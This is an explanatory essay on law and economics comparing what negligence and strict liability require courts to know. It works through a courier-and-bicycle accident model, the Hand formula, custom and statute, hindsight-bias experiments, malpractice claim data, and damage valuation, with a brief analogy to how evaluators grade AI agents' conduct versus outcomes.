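# What negligence and strict liability each require an adjudicator to know

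## Negligence, strict liability and what each asks a court to find

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules in tort law for deciding whether someone who has harmed another person must pay for it. Tort law is the part of private law that lets the victim of an accident sue whoever caused it. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if he took less than due care, the level of care the court requires of him, whereas under strict liability he pays for the harm he caused however careful he was. The economist Shavell (2005) observes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule today and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

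Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) write that strict liability predominated in most common-law jurisdictions before the nineteenth century, that negligence replaced it in the early and middle decades of that century, and that strict liability has since recovered some ground, notably in claims over defective products. In England, strict liability grew out of a case that *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes. John Rylands built a reservoir on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mines, leaving them unusable. In 1868 the House of Lords held Rylands responsible although he was not at fault. Under a negligence rule, the judges would have had to decide what a careful reservoir owner does about old mine shafts.

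Economists compare negligence and strict liability chiefly by how they affect people's behavior. They also compare the rules by informational burden, meaning what an adjudicator (whoever must reach the verdict, such as a judge or jury) has to find out to apply a rule correctly, and how much it costs to find out. The usual claim is that negligence carries the heavier burden. That claim comes from a simple model of accidents and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, so the model needs to be explained first.

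### The accident model

Liability matters because people do not automatically count the harm that falls on others. Harvard University's teaching essay *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* illustrates this with a chimney. There is a 1% chance that a spark will set a roof alight and do $10,000 of damage, so the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100. A device that catches sparks costs $80. If the roof is the chimney owner's, he will buy the device without legal pressure. If the wind carries the sparks to a neighbour's roof, the device is worth just as much to the two households together, but the owner has no selfish reason to buy it. A rule that makes him pay for the fire damage can give him that reason.

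The standard model generalises this. Let x be what the potential injurer spends on care, with time and effort counted as money. An accident does harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further unit of care reduces it by less than the one before. Expected harm is then p(x)h, and the total cost to society is

x + p(x)h.

Optimal care, written x*, is the value of x that minimizes this sum. It does not usually give the fewest accidents, because care also takes time and money, and past some point another unit of care costs more than the harm it prevents.

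Suppose a courier drives a van each day down a narrow lane where a neighbour keeps a bicycle worth 1,000. If he takes no special care, he has a 10% chance of crushing it within a year. Slowing down costs him 20 a year in lost time and cuts the risk to 5%. Slowing down and folding in the mirrors costs 35 and cuts it to 3%. He could also stop each time and get out to check the gap, which costs 60 and cuts it to 2%. Shavell (2002) uses a similar example of drivers and bicyclists in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, and suggests that readers picture damage to bicycles rather than riders, since money may not fully make up for a serious injury.

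| Cost of care (x) | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society, and driver's cost under strict liability | Driver's cost under negligence, with due care at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 35 | 3% | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 2% | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Total cost is lowest at 35, so x* is 35. The first 20 spent on care removes 50 of expected harm, and the next 15 removes another 20. The last 25, which has the driver get out to check the gap, removes only 10, so it is not worth spending from society's point of view.

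If the driver is strictly liable, he pays for his own care and also pays 1,000 whenever he crushes the bicycle. His expected cost at each level of care is therefore the same as society's, so minimizing his own cost also minimizes society's. He compares totals of 100, 70, 65 and 80 and spends 35 on care, which gives the lowest total, 65, without anyone having to tell him that 35 is the right amount.

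Negligence also leads the driver to spend 35 on care if the court sets due care at that level. If he spends 0 or 20, he must pay for any accident, so his expected costs are still 100 or 70. If he spends 35, he owes nothing even if an accident happens, so his total cost is 35. Spending 60 would also protect him from liability, but he would gain nothing from the extra 25.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. When the court sets due care at x*, no injurer will spend more than x*, because x* is already enough to escape liability. He will not spend less either, because he would then be liable and his expected cost would be x + p(x)h. By the definition of x*, that sum is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is at least x*, his total cost if he meets the standard. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, was the first to show that both rules lead injurers to take optimal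 care, and later work on the economics of accidents largely builds on that equivalence.

The rules differ in who bears the remaining harm. When the driver spends 35, the bicycle is still exposed to an expected loss of 30 a year, which falls on the driver under strict liability and on the neighbour under negligence. Shavell points out another difference in the 2005 survey. If everyone behaves as the model predicts, a court applying negligence never finds anyone liable, while a court applying strict liability continues to do so as long as accidents happen. But the driver meets the negligence standard only because he expects the court to know where it lies and to notice if he falls short, so the court needs that knowledge even if it seldom has to use it.

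### What the court needs to know

If negligence and strict liability produce the same care, the choice between them must depend on something else, and one possibility is how much the court must know. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell explains that a court applying strict liability need only observe the harm h, while a court applying negligence must also observe the injurer's actual care x and calculate optimal care x*. The earlier Shavell chapters use a driver's speed as an example. A court applying negligence must establish both how fast the driver was going and what speed was appropriately safe. To determine the safe speed, it needs to know what different levels of care cost and how much each reduces the risk.

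In the case of the lane, a court applying strict liability learns that the bicycle was worth 1,000 and orders the driver to pay 1,000. A court applying negligence also needs that figure, because a negligent driver will owe that amount. It needs most of the rest of the table too: how much time slowing down would have taken, how much more the mirrors would have added, and how each would have changed the chance of an accident. Then it has to find out which row of the table matches what the driver did, perhaps years later and without a witness.

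"Calculate" and "observe" involve different kinds of fact here. The bicycle's value and the driver's conduct are facts about what happened, though they may be hard to prove. The figure of 35 is a conclusion drawn largely from facts about what did not happen, namely the precautions the driver left out and the accidents they would have prevented. A court can sometimes avoid reconstructing the whole table by considering a single omitted precaution, as under the Hand formula, but it still needs to know that precaution's cost and its effect on the risk.

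Under strict liability the calculation still has to be done, but by the driver. Schäfer and Schönenberger count this as an advantage of the rule, since the injurer bears the cost of searching for the optimal level of care and is often the better person to search, because he is likely to know the activity. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) give an earlier version of this idea in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of their *Yale Law Journal* article on strict liability. They argue that a judge or jury applying the Hand formula has to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them. Under the test they propose, the court decides only which party was in the best position to do that weighing and act on the answer, and it places the loss on that party. This is easier than finding x*, but it requires more than observing h, because a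 court has to know something about drivers, bicycle owners and lanes to say who is best placed to judge the risks of a lane. Shavell's court has less to do because his model specifies who the injurer is and assumes that he has all the relevant knowledge.

Care usually has several parts, and a court can include in the standard of due care only those it can check. Negligence therefore does not encourage the others. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror, which a court is unlikely to discover. The driver has no legal reason under negligence to glance as often as he should. Under strict liability, every part of his care affects what he expects to pay, including the parts nobody else can see. Shavell's 2018 article gives a commercial example. A construction firm that must pay for any crane accident might replace an old crane with a safer one. Under negligence,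 the same firm might keep the old crane, knowing that a victim would struggle to produce evidence of a clear need for a newer one.

Strict liability requires a court to find less in each case, but that does not necessarily make it cheaper for the legal system as a whole. The Harvard University essay first says that it is cheaper because the court has fewer questions to answer, then concedes that a larger number of lawsuits may cancel the saving. Shavell finds that neither rule is clearly cheaper in advance. Under strict liability, victims will sue whenever their harm exceeds the cost of suing, whereas under negligence many will not, because they know that the injurer was careful. But each disputed case costs more under negligence, since someone has to establish the level of care, and the parties are less likely to settle.

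### What the claim takes for granted

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), the best-known article on the two rules, extended the model from care to activity levels, meaning how much or how often people do the risky thing, and showed that negligence leaves injurers doing too much of it. For that argument, the article assumed that the legal system has no administrative costs, and it set aside who bears risk and whether wealth is fairly distributed. For ease of exposition, it also assumed that courts have no difficulty telling whether a party took due care. Only the concluding comments suggest that strict liability may be easier to apply, as one possible explanation among others for the growth of manufacturers' liability. Because the article mostly assumed away the difficulty of applying negligence, it is neither the source of the argument that negligence requires more of courts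 nor a good citation for it.

The proposition assumes, among other things, that the court can measure the harm and knows who or what caused it. Many harms, unlike the loss of a bicycle, have no price. The Harvard University essay describes the strict-liability court's only task as deciding whether the defendant caused the injury, while Shavell describes it as observing how large the harm was. A real court has to do both. The 1980 article explicitly sets aside causal limits on liability.

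The model also assumes that the injurer can pay. If the driver does not have 1,000, the threat of liability will not influence him in the way the table shows. Finally, the model assumes that only the injurer can reduce the risk, which economists call a unilateral accident. If the neighbour could have kept the bicycle indoors, a court would normally want to take that into account, so it would have to work out due care for the neighbour even though the driver is strictly liable. Shavell accepts that the informational advantage of strict liability is smaller in such cases.

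Strict liability also produces optimal care only if the driver knows his own table, at least approximately, and acts on it. The court doesn't need to learn p(x) because the rule relies on the driver to know it already. While some of the basic model's simplifications favour strict liability, another greatly favours negligence by assuming that the court observes the injurer's care with perfect accuracy.

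### Evaluators of AI systems

Like courts, evaluators of AI systems can look either at what was done or at what came of it. An evaluator is a person or program that judges an AI system's outputs or actions for training, testing or approval. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three kinds of evaluator, which it calls "graders": ordinary code that checks for specific conditions, another AI model working from written criteria, and human reviewers. Developers use tests to compare versions of a system before release and to check that a new version can still do what the old one did. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program turns the evaluator's verdict into a number called the reward and adjusts the system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Reward influences behaviour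 somewhat as damages do for the driver in the lane, but the driver reads the rule and works out what to do, while training changes the system itself.

An evaluator can make a conduct judgment, which is whether an action was acceptable given what could be known when the system took it, or a consequence measurement, which is based on what the action brought about. The first resembles negligence and the second strict liability. Anthropic's guide similarly distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of what an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) wrote and did during a test, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the test ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In another example from the guide, an agent handles a customer's refund. One check is whether the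 refund went through, and another is whether the agent verified the customer's identity first. An agent that skipped the identity check but happened to be dealing with the right person would pass the first check and fail the second.

The parallel with the courts is useful but loose. The crushed bicycle was a real loss, while a reservation in a test database has not yet affected any traveller. In the accident model, the court can observe h, and the market has already put a price on the bicycle. In an AI test, somebody has to decide beforehand what will count as a good or bad result, and that decision can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the user than the test had allowed for, which was counted as a failure.

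## Deciding whether care was sufficient

To decide whether the courier in the lane took due care, a court must determine which precautions were open to him, what each would have cost, how much each would have reduced the chance of an accident, and what he actually did. As Schwartz (1998) points out in *Legal Error*, the judge or jury would in principle have to compare the costs and benefits of different levels of care and pick the best. It is hard to imagine a jury doing this, and much of negligence law consists of ways to avoid it.

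### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted the Anna C's mooring lines badly, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in the Anna C. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before. The barge tipped over, lost the flour and sank.

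The tug's side was plainly negligent. The harder question was whether the barge's owner had been careless too, by leaving her unattended, and should bear part of the loss. The answer came in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court that sits in New York. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, went through more than a dozen earlier decisions on unattended vessels and found no general rule in them. There could be none, he explained, because an owner's duty varies with the probability P that the vessel will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

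B < PL.

Lawyers call this the Hand formula. Taken literally, it is slightly wrong, because PL is the whole expected harm and a precaution usually removes only part of it. If the courier has already slowed down, the remaining expected harm is 50. Getting out to check the gap would cost him another 40, which is less than 50, so on a literal reading he is liable for staying in his seat. But getting out would only reduce the expected harm to 20, so he would be spending 40 to remove 30. It makes more sense to compare the cost of the precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, which is how economists read the formula.

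Hand put no figures into it. He observed that the January days were short, that wartime traffic kept the harbour busy, and that crews were constantly moving barges in and out, so someone was likely to do the work in haste. But he also noted that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse, and he left open whether the same held at night. The bargee had been away for twenty-one hours, and the court took the story he had made up to explain his absence as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner recovered in full for the collision but bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

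So the court needed much less than Schwartz's complete calculation. It only had to know which of two quantities was larger, and a rough idea of each was enough because one seemed clearly larger. A rough idea is not enough when the two are close, and the opinion gives no guidance for that case.

Despite the formula's later fame, courts virtually ignored it for two decades, according to White in *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula*. It came back into fashion only when Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, became a federal appeals judge. White compares the formula with a California case about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. The court condemned Ford for weighing human lives and limbs against profits, which is uncomfortably close to what a judge does under the formula. White argues that weighing costs against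 benefits is a neutral technique, but that nobody can apply it without first making a moral choice about what to count. An adjudicator therefore has to decide some things that evidence about the accident cannot settle.

### One step or the whole staircase

A court may need only a small part of the table, as the lane example shows. Suppose the driver slowed down, at a cost of 20, but left his mirrors out and crushed the bicycle. Folding them in would have cost another 15 and cut expected harm from 50 to 30. He was in breach because he saved 15 by exposing his neighbour to an extra 20 of expected harm. The court can decide this without knowing what getting out of the van would have achieved.

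The same arithmetic can mislead a court that compares doing everything with doing nothing. Getting out each time costs 60 and reduces expected harm from 100 to 20. The whole package looks worthwhile because it costs less than the 80 of harm it prevents, but its last step, from 35 to 60, costs 25 and prevents only 10. Shavell's table of drivers and bicyclists has the same problem. High care costs 6 and reduces expected harm by 7 compared with no care, but the step from moderate to high care costs 3 and reduces it by only 2.

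This mistake does no injustice to a driver who spent nothing on care, because he was in breach anyway. But if the court concludes that due care is 60 and applies that standard to the next driver, who spent 35, exactly as he should have, it will wrongly find him negligent.

The cure is to compare each step with the one before it, an approach that goes back to Brown's 1973 article. If the driver spent x and could have spent a further amount d, he is in breach when

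d < [p(x) − p(x + d)]h,

that is, when the extra care costs less than the expected harm it removes. Because returns to care diminish in the standard model, total cost falls steadily until x* and rises steadily after it. Any additional step that lowers total cost therefore proves that the driver stopped short of x*. The court learns that he did too little without learning how much would have been enough.

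| Driver spent | Omitted precaution | Extra cost | Expected harm removed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Folding the mirrors | 15 | 20 | Breach |
| 20 | Folding the mirrors and getting out | 40 | 30 | No breach |
| 35 | Getting out | 25 | 10 | No breach |
| 0 | All of them | 60 | 80 | Breach |

The two rows for the driver who spent 20 give opposite findings about the same conduct. He took too little care, but a plaintiff who argues that he should have taken every precaution will lose. One untaken precaution that passes the test is enough to prove breach, but a failed test shows only that the particular precaution was not worth taking.

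It therefore matters who chooses the precaution. The law professor Mark Grady has described negligence suits as contests over a single untaken precaution, which the plaintiff names and the court assesses. On this account, the plaintiff has good reason to look for a precaution whose benefit would have far exceeded its cost, since that is the easiest kind of case to prove. Birger (2015), in *Negligence as Optimization Puzzles*, reports that nearly every economic scholar of torts, including Grady and Shavell, has adopted the step-by-step reading, as have the drafters of the American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law.

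A court applying negligence can find breach if it knows the cost and effect of one precaution, so the claim that it must know x* is too strong. But to estimate that effect, the court still has to know how likely an accident would have been if the driver had acted differently. The incremental test therefore lets the court skip most of the table, but not the kind of entry that is hardest to fill in. The test also does little to help the driver. He has to decide how to drive before anyone has named a precaution, and he can be sure of escaping liability only if he has taken every precaution that a plaintiff could later show to be worthwhile, which means finding x* himself.

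Birger objects that the test depends on the simple form of the standard model, whereas precautions often interact. Suppose the courier could fit a camera for 10 and a brighter lamp for 10, and that in the dark lane neither helps alone but together they reduce expected harm by 40. A court that assesses each one separately finds that it costs 10 and prevents no harm, so the courier escapes liability although he should have bought both. Precautions can also duplicate each other. If a driver has already bought an expensive safeguard, a cheap one may be pointless, and leaving it out is then not a breach, although it would be for a driver without the expensive one.

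A plaintiff can deal with the camera and the lamp by naming them as a single precaution, if he realises that they work together. Birger proposes a more ambitious remedy. He rejects comparing all possible sets of precautions as unworkable, and would have courts choose among intermediate methods according to how the precautions interact and how their benefits rise with spending. This may well give better answers, but a court that knows which method to choose already has much of the information that the incremental test was meant to make unnecessary.

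### Borrowed answers

Courts also avoid the calculation by relying on one that somebody else has made, or may be presumed to have made, and the most obvious source is custom. If couriers who use lanes like this one generally fold in their mirrors, a court can treat folding as due care. It then has to find out only what couriers do and whether this one did it. This works if the trade has weighed the costs and probabilities properly, and there is some reason to doubt that it has when the harm falls on outsiders such as the neighbour.

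The classic decision on the limits of custom is also by Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the evening one would have warned the tugs in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Neither tug heard it, because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work. The tugs' owner could point out that only one line in the business supplied its tugs with receivers. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to a tug towing half a mile of barges.

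That amounts to comparing B with PL, fifteen years before Hand wrote down the symbols. But for a different part of the finding, he relied on what others in the trade had done. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater that afternoon, the first because its master had the milder morning forecast and a falling barometer, and the rest partly because they saw him do it. Hand remarked that courts rarely have the opinion of impartial experts who formed it in the same circumstances and acted on it. Because those masters had judged the risk before anyone knew there would be a gale, the court had evidence of how the danger looked to people at sea and did not have to reconstruct it four years later.

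In *Carroll Towing*, Hand still allowed that if bargees customarily went ashore at night, custom might settle whether a bargee could be absent then. Malpractice law relies on custom much more heavily. Frakes, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that it sets its working standards by deferring to what physicians customarily do, and that financial and other influences shape those customs. A court that adopts such a standard can easily decide whether care was sufficient, but it also adopts any flaws in the custom.

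A statute can serve the same purpose. If the lane has a speed limit of 10 miles an hour, a court may treat driving faster as a breach in itself, so it only has to establish how fast the van was going. The legislature is supposed to have done the weighing already, but it did so for lanes in general, and its limit may not suit this one. Obeying a statute therefore does not usually prove that someone took due care. The statute must also have been about the danger that materialised. In the tugboat case, a statute required certain vessels to carry radio transmitters for calling for help. Hand set it aside because it had nothing to do with receiving forecasts.

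Custom and statute help a court with the standard, while *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", helps when nobody can show what the defendant did. A court may infer carelessness from the accident if it is of a kind that seldom happens without carelessness and the cause was in the defendant's control. In the textbook case, decided in England in 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong in the warehouse, and the court did not require him to. Hand drew a similar inference about the lost coal barges, without using the Latin. March gales are not unusual on that coast, so barges that sank in one were presumably unfit for the voyage. He thought the case might rest on that inference, but he went on to examine the pumps.

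The reliability of the inference depends on how often careful people have such accidents and how common careless people are, which the court may not know. In the lane, a driver who takes no special care has a 10% chance of crushing the bicycle in a year, and one who takes optimal care has a 3% chance. If half of all drivers are careless, then among every 200 drivers, careless ones will cause about ten accidents and careful ones about three, so a court that infers carelessness from a crushed bicycle will be right 77% of the time. If only one driver in ten is careless, it will be right 27% of the time. With falling barrels, the inference is safe almost regardless of how many warehousemen are careless, because careful ones hardly ever drop a barrel on anyone. If everybody took due care, as the basic model predicts, the inference would always be wrong.

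### Care that stays out of sight

None of these methods lets a court assess care that leaves no trace, such as a driver's glances at his rear-view mirror or a tired courier's attention on the fortieth delivery of the day. A plaintiff cannot cite a failure to take a precaution if he has no way to show that failure. *Res ipsa loquitur* helps a little, because a court can infer from the accident that the driver was not looking, even if nobody was watching him. But it helps only with accidents that attentive drivers rarely have.

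The negligence test leaves out the frequency of an activity for a different reason. A court would struggle to establish how often the van should use the lane, though how often it does may be easy to prove. Suppose that using the lane instead of the main road is worth 50 a year to the courier. Driving there with due care costs him 35 and leaves 30 of expected harm, 65 in all, so he ought to take the main road. Under negligence he pays only the 35, because a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he gains 15 by using the lane. Under strict liability he would pay the full 65 and stay away. More generally, a trip is worth making only if its value to the driver is at least x* + p(x*)h, but a driver who meets the negligence standard will make it as long as it is worth at least x* to him.

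To correct this through a finding of breach, a court would have to know the 50, which depends on the courier's business, his alternatives and perhaps his preferences. As a defendant, he would have a strong reason to exaggerate it. Strict liability gets the right result even if only the courier knows the figure. The gap is large in American law because, as Shavell notes, courts there impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and they have classed operating a dam and putting on a firework display as common. Shavell also concedes that negligence has a corresponding advantage on the victim's side, because the neighbour bears the loss when a careful driver hits his bicycle and so has a reason to keep it out of the lane more often.

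Stephen Gilles, another law professor, has replied to the general claim about activity levels by arguing that courts applying negligence do sometimes judge them. The tugboat case partly supports him. Hand faulted the masters for being at sea at all, not for how they handled their tows once the storm had broken, because prudent masters with the evening forecast would have found the risk greater than the urgency of the voyage warranted. He was judging whether they should have engaged in the activity, and he took its value into account. But his judgment concerned one voyage on one night, when four other tows were already sheltering in a nearby harbour. To decide that a company sends too many coal barges up the coast each winter, a court would need to know what the coal trade is worth at different volumes, and it could not learn that from what four prudent masters did.

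### Judging after the accident

Schwartz complained in a survey that scholars had worked out in detail how legal error would affect behaviour while knowing almost nothing about how often courts err. Experiments cannot measure that rate, but they can show which way people's judgment tends to go wrong. The most relevant error here is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand and how easily others could have foreseen it. Courts applying negligence are especially exposed to this bias because they are supposed to judge what the defendant could have known before the accident, but almost always hear only about defendants whose conduct was followed by one.

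Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to half an hour of recorded testimony with slides. Some heard a planning hearing, in which the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it in winter, when ice or debris could lodge underneath and cause a flood. Others heard a trial, in which the city had decided against an operator, the river had flooded in the first winter, and a bakery was suing. The same six witnesses gave almost the same evidence in both versions. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so participants were explicitly told to decide for hiring the operator, in the hearing, or against the city, in the trial, if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

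At the hearing, 6 of 25 participants (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the trial versions, 29 of 51 (56.9%) held the city liable for not having hired one. The judge had warned some of those 51 about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have turned out. The warning made no difference. Among those who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

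This result is particularly awkward for negligence because the experimenters had left participants only the probability of harm, P, to estimate. They had already named the untaken precaution, fixed its cost and the harm, and turned the Hand formula into a single threshold. Knowledge of the flood still more than doubled the share of participants who thought the city should have acted. The participants were applying an incremental test, so using one does not prevent this effect.

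Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that a plaintiff bears the burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame than a planning meeting does. Participants who reached the same decision gave similar probability estimates with and without hindsight, so some may have decided first and then chosen a percentage to match.

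A more basic objection is that learning from the outcome may not always be a mistake. The most common estimates in the study were 5% and 15%. Someone who thought these equally likely would have put the risk at 10%. After a flood in the first winter, they should think 15% three times as likely as 5%, which raises their estimate to 12.5%, enough to justify the operator. The *Columbia Law Review* article *Hindsight Evidence* similarly argues that an outcome can be real evidence about the earlier risk, and that courts have no consistent way of dealing with it. That is a fair point about trials in which the defendant knew more about the danger than the court ever will. It does not excuse the participants in the bridge study, who were told to use only what the city could have known when it made the decision.

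Baron and Hershey (1988) had already ruled out this excuse in another way. They asked people to rate medical decisions and monetary gambles, and made sure the raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The raters could therefore learn nothing new about the quality of a decision from a bad outcome. They still rated the thinking as worse when things turned out badly, even though those who were asked agreed that they should not consider outcomes.

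Later work supports this. The Jury Expert, a magazine about trial research, describes a 1999 experiment by Hastie and colleagues about a railroad that wanted to keep running trains despite an order to stop. Only 33% of those who judged before any accident would have stopped the trains, but 67% of those who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals found the railroad negligent. Bigus and Georgiou reviewed experiments published up to 2021 and also found that people who know of a bad outcome consider it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent.

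Experts' judgments of care are also affected by the outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two versions. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every reviewer knew that the patient had been injured, so the severity of the injury alone was enough to change the ratings. Courts that defer to medical custom usually learn what the custom is from expert witnesses, who are doctors much like the reviewers in this study.

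### What happens to real claims

The best evidence from actual disputes suggests that courts do not find too many defendants negligent, despite the reasons above to expect that they would. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians read the insurer's file and the medical records for each of 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. The physicians judged whether there had been an injury and, if so, whether a medical error had caused it. The researchers then compared these judgments with the outcome of each claim.

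Of the 889 claims in which the physicians saw an error, 73% ended in a payment, compared with 28% of the 515 that involved an injury but no error. Including a few dozen claims that involved no injury, the outcome matched the claim's merit 73% of the time. Errors that went unpaid were more common than payments without an error, at 16% of all claims against about 10%. The gap was wider among the 208 claims that went to a verdict, where the physicians' judgments imply that 52 plaintiffs wrongly lost and only 11 wrongly won.

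This does not show that juries are immune to hindsight. Insurers settle most of the strong claims, so the ones left for trial are unusually doubtful. The plaintiff also bears the burden of proof, which the bridge experiment left out. The physicians, too, knew that every patient had come to harm. If they were like the anesthesiologists, they saw some errors where there were none, and a jury that rightly rejected such a claim would count as mistaken. Studdert and colleagues also note that the files revealed whether the insurer had paid. This may have made the physicians more likely to see errors in paid claims, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

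The standard for judging error is imprecise in any case. When a second physician reviewed a tenth of the files without seeing the first review, the two agreed moderately well about error, with a kappa score of 0.63 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The score was 0.80 for surgery but 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. A surgical slip is presumably easier to recognise than a failure to suspect a disease, which has to be judged by what the symptoms suggested at the time. The physicians described almost a quarter of the claims as close calls. They were also looking for error, which is not quite the same as negligence in law, although Studdert and colleagues remark that experts have trouble explaining the difference.

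The more confident the physicians were that an error had occurred, the more often claims succeeded. The share rose at every step, from 19% where they saw little or no evidence of error to 84% where they were virtually certain of one. Among paid claims, the average payment was $313,205 for those without error and $521,560 for those with one. The parties seem to have discounted weak claims as well as refusing some of them. A settlement allows that kind of discount, but a yes-or-no finding of breach does not.

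A 73% match with merit is less impressive when compared with the result of paying every claim unread. Because 62% of these claims involved an error, an insurer who did that would have matched merit 62% of the time, so the files, experts and lawyers added 11 percentage points. The comparison overstates how well paying every claim would work, because people with weaker claims would soon hear of it and file too. But it roughly indicates how well the negligence inquiry sorted good claims from bad among the people who did sue.

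The sorting was slow and expensive. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar plaintiffs received in compensation, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other costs of the dispute. The plaintiffs' share of those costs is an estimate that assumes their lawyers took the usual 35%. Defending a claim cost an average of $42,015 if it ended out of court and $112,968 if it went to trial. Claims that did involve an error accounted for 78% of these costs, so most of the money was not spent on baseless suits. The parties could also be disputing whether the treatment caused the injury and how much the injury was worth, so only part of the money went on deciding breach. They would have had to settle those other two questions under strict liability too.

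## Measuring harm and tracing it to its cause

A court that applies strict liability must decide whether a courier harmed anyone, how much the harm is worth, whether he or something else caused it, and whether it is a kind of harm he must pay for, but not whether he drove carefully. These questions are easy when his van has crushed a bicycle and a witness has read the number plate. The claim that strict liability requires a court only to measure the harm is true of such cases, but it becomes less accurate the more a case differs from them.

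### What a harm is worth

Harm is the difference between how the victim is now and how he would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe the latter. For a bicycle, the market price is enough to measure the harm. In Shavell's example of a shop fire, the owner can produce a bill for the repairs but has to guess at the profits he would have made. Sometimes it is unclear whether there is any harm yet, as when a worker has breathed in a dangerous dust but is not ill.

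Death and pain have no market price, so courts use substitute measures. For a death, American courts traditionally compensate the survivors for their own losses, mainly the income the dead person would have shared with them and, in many states, something for lost companionship. Courts usually award nothing for the value of the life to the person who died, so an injurer who kills a pensioner without dependants may owe very little. Economists prefer to value life by what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use values of roughly that size, far above what many families recover in court.

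An American judge typically tells the jury to award a reasonable amount for pain and gives it no scale. English judges set the figure themselves and consult published ranges based on earlier awards. Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein (1989) examined how closely American jury awards followed the severity of the injury in *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort*. Severity was the best predictor they had, but it explained only about two-fifths of the variation, and awards for injuries in the same class of severity could differ many times over. Some of the remaining variation is not error, because two people with the same injury may have different wages and medical bills, but the awards are still far from a direct observation of h.

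A court can sometimes award the average loss in every case without changing an injurer's incentives. Suppose half the bicycles in lanes like this one are worth 500 and half are worth 1,500, and the courier cannot tell them apart. He expects to pay the same whether the court values each bicycle exactly or awards 1,000 for every one, so he spends 35 on care in either case. Shavell concludes that courts could often use rough averages, perhaps from a table, and that a rough estimate of a speculative loss may be better than leaving it out. He is more critical of legal limits on damages, which reduce awards for the largest losses without raising the others, so the average payment falls below the average harm.

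Average awards work poorly when the injurer has better information about the likely harm than the average reflects. If the courier knows that his neighbour owns a racing bicycle worth 3,000, he should get out and check the gap, because total cost is 120 if he checks and 125 if he only slows down and folds in the mirrors. A flat award of 1,000 gives him no reason to check. Shavell credits the economist Kathryn Spier with a second exception, which arises when care makes accidents milder as well as rarer. A driver who would pay 1,000 whether he caused a scratch or a wreck has no reason to try to make an accident milder. A court therefore needs some idea of what injurers know and what they can influence to judge whether an average is good enough.

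The parties will still seek a precise measure of harm. A victim will spend up to a dollar to prove his harm was a dollar greater, and the injurer will spend as much to prove it was a dollar less, even if the answer would not have changed how anybody drove.

A court that finds breach must also value the harm, so none of this directly favours negligence. But a strict-liability court must value harm in every successful claim, including those against careful injurers.

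### Harm that nobody traces

In the basic model, the courier pays for every bicycle he crushes. If the neighbour finds out who did it only half the time, the courier's expected payments under strict liability halve at every level of care. His own cost is now lowest at a care level of 20, so he still slows down but no longer folds in his mirrors.

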